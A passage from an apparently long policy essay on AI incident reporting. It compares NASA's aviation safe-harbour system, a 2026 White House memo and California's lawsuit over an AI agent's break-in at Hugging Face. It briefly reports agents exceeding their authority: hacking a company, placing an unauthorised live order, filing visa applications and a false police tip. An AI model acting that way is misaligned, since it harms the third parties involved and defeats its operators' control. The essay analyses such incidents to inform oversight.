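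| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Still open |

Wei and Heim also reviewed reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Several of these collect reports from many kinds of people. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems, a much higher rate than for drug side effects. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. It probably also helps that a dead bird on the runway is easy to recognise as evidence of a collision.

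Nearly all of these proposals are on the bottom rung of the five-rung ladder, where a person writes the report. GovAI's rule on preserving data would add something like the sealed recorder on the second rung. CSET comes closest to automatic reporting. It recommends exploring automated ways to collect technical and contextual information but leaves the details to later work.

None of the proposals appears to call for agents to alert a regulator directly, or to explain why not. One likely reason is that the proposals are mostly meant to establish why an incident happened, which a machine usually can't report a second after placing an order. NHTSA turned down tamper-evident crash records, saying that new hardware and software were outside the scope of a reporting scheme.

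There is more disagreement about whether to protect companies that report. Wei and Heim found that schemes rarely try to achieve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite rules. Staff are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't lead to a fine, but a scheme without fines does little to hold anyone responsible. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate scheme for each goal.

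### How US pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known safe harbour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA pays for. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

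The FAA first tried to collect reports of close calls itself. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the collection of reports in 1976.

The system is open to pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. It works like this:

1. Someone who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
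2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for more information.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, without keeping a copy.
4. The analysts remove the names of people and companies, and delete or blur dates and other details that could identify them.
5. NASA can then add the report to a public database. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA also alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

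The reporter gets two protections. First, the FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the stamped strip shows that the pilot reported within ten days. The second protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

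These protections don't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows the pilot is unfit to fly. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them.

NASA has received more than two million reports in total, recently roughly 100,000 a year, so aviation workers evidently trust its reporting system. The number of crashes it has prevented is much harder to estimate. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is. And somebody still has to act on them. Pilots had used the system for years to report close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington before an army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

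An AI reporting system like NASA's would protect companies less than they might hope. It would cover the order for thirty chairs if the clerk cancelled it in time, but probably not the Hugging Face break-in, which looks more like an accident than a close call. NASA's system protects individuals from the FAA, but it doesn't protect airlines from their passengers' lawsuits. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a confidential channel for an engineer who had accidentally connected a test to the internet and noticed before the agent did any damage.

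### The White House's offer to companies

In November 2026 the federal government proposed broader protection for those who report incidents. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Super Intelligence Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also wanted clearer, less duplicative reporting requirements.

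Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that a White House memo of 7 December tells agencies to review their policies immediately and encourage companies to share information. The agencies have 12 months to do this, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

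Accounts of the November proposal differ on whether it would protect a company whose own agent caused the damage. Newsroom America describes it as relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. But LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) presents it as leniency towards AI companies whose models carry out attacks. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites an unnamed official, likewise says the aim was to get AI companies to report.

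Shielding the victim of an incident would be a very different policy from shielding the agent's developer. A hospital that an agent has broken into may keep quiet because it fears a fine for poor security, so protecting the hospital from that fine could lead it to report the break-in. Protecting the developer might also produce a report, but the company most able to prevent the next break-in could then escape penalties.

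If the shield does cover developers, it reverses the administration's earlier position. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that in October the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe.

The memo would do little for automatic reports. It encourages voluntary reporting, so a report that a machine sends because the law requires it might not qualify. It also directs federal agencies, so it can't by itself stop a state or an injured company from suing. National standards for AI developers' incident reports may matter more. Constantin (2026) says in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that Emil Michael told the November meeting these standards were making progress.

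### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, four days after that meeting, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The suit shows what lawsuits can do that incident reports can't. California officials had said the break-in fell below the threshold in the state's reporting law, but that doesn't prevent the state from suing over it. In a lawsuit, the state can seek internal messages and question engineers under oath. It can also ask the court to make a company pay or change its practices. A developer that expects to pay for foreseeable damage has a financial reason to prevent it, even if nobody reads its incident reports.

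It is unclear how well this works for agents. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show if the company never wanted its agent to break in. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who should pay. Lawsuits can also take years, and other developers may repeat the mistake in the meantime.

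The prospect of a lawsuit also discourages candour. Hoefer notes that a report on what failed and what the engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI had published a technical report on the break-in before California sued, and courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. Another developer's lawyers may now recommend a shorter report. Still, Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

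### What would immunity mean for a machine's report?

A safe harbour is meant to persuade someone to reveal a mistake they could have hidden. If an agent's software sends the report automatically, the company can't hide the mistake, so it doesn't need persuading.

Immunity could still influence what people do before and after the report. A company that fears lawsuits may choose narrow reporting triggers and log few details. Afterwards, a worried manager who has to complete the report may write as little as possible.

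Existing US rules for machine-recorded data protect some reporters from penalties but not others. The FAA promises not to punish airlines or their staff over data from approved flight monitoring programmes, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Those programmes are voluntary, so airlines might leave if the promise were withdrawn. Power plants are required to monitor their emissions and get no such promise. If the readings show that a plant emitted more sulphur dioxide than its allowances cover, it owes a set penalty for every extra ton. An AI agent required by law to report would be in much the same position as the power plant.

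A company probably couldn't refuse by claiming that its agent's report would incriminate it, because the US Supreme Court has long held that corporations have no right against self-incrimination.

Courts would also have to decide what an automatic report proves. US courts often accept data that a machine generates by itself, because the rule against hearsay (second-hand statements) applies only to statements by people. A log entry showing that the purchasing agent opened the live site at 10:03 should therefore be fairly easy to use as evidence. Courts may be less willing to accept a classifier's conclusion that the agent disobeyed its instructions. In 2025 the federal courts' rules committee published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated conclusions to the standard for expert witnesses, but exempt simple instruments.

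The following division seems reasonable:

| Part of the report | Use in court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions and actions | Allowed | The injured party may have no other proof |
| A classifier's alarm | Allowed only if the court finds the classifier reliable | Most alarms may be false |
| Staff's explanation of the cause | Not allowed, unless they lied | Staff will otherwise write as little as they can |

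US transport law has a precedent for this. The parties to a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on the cause of an accident, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

Suppose the supplier sued over the cost of shipping the thirty chairs. The supplier could use the log to show that the agent had placed the order on the live site. It couldn't quote what the manager admitted to the regulator, that the login should never have worked on both sites, but it could try to prove that from other evidence, such as the company's settings.

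For near misses, the authority could go further and promise to impose no penalties as long as the company fixes the fault. Nobody has suffered a loss that needs compensating, and these are the cases a company would find easiest to leave out of its triggers.

### The case against any mandate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and collect unnecessary information. He also said reports could lead to litigation, and would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

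His point about cost is stronger if the reports are automatic. Take the earlier illustration of a detector that scans 100 million sessions a day and sends 900 true reports and 10,000 false ones. NHTSA's crash reports cost companies about $253 each in labour. If staff spent as much on completing each of the agents' reports, the total would be

10,900 reports × $253 × 365 days ≈ $1 billion a year

and more than nine-tenths of it would go on false alarms. The objection is much weaker for reports triggered by fixed rules, which should raise far fewer false alarms.

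Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that reporting can reduce a company's litigation risk. In court, a company has to show that it acted reasonably, and it can point to its participation in safety monitoring and the problems it fixed as a result. Reporting would hurt a company that had received twenty reports of the same fault and done nothing, but that is not a defect in the scheme.

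Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* argues more broadly that people should generally be free to try new technology without getting approval. An agent that had to carry an approved recorder would need a kind of permission, and a start-up would find the recorder harder to afford than OpenAI would. But incident reports come after release and needn't delay it. Waymo has expanded quickly while reporting its crashes to NHTSA, although its cars didn't need a new recorder to comply with the order.

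Privacy advocates would object to the surveillance, as some did when Los Angeles collected data on scooter rides. Requiring reports to include only times, versions and broken rules would address much of this objection, but only if the authority didn't add more fields after every scandal.

Companies might also respond to a mandate by logging less. That could be worse than having no mandate, because OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their 2026 incidents in records they had chosen to keep. GovAI's proposal to specify what data developers must preserve would address this for developers, but it would be harder to apply to customers who have paid for a service that keeps no data.

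Some supporters think the industry itself would benefit. Sean McGregor, who launched a public collection of AI failures called the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one. He says customers trust aviation more because the government knows how safe it is per mile.

Thierer and the Future Society both want mandatory reporting to focus on the most serious events, so they may disagree less than they seem to. A rule about very specific capabilities might well cover the break-ins of 2026, since hacking is an obvious capability to include. It would probably leave out the visa applications and the false police tip, which only required a model to fill in a web form.
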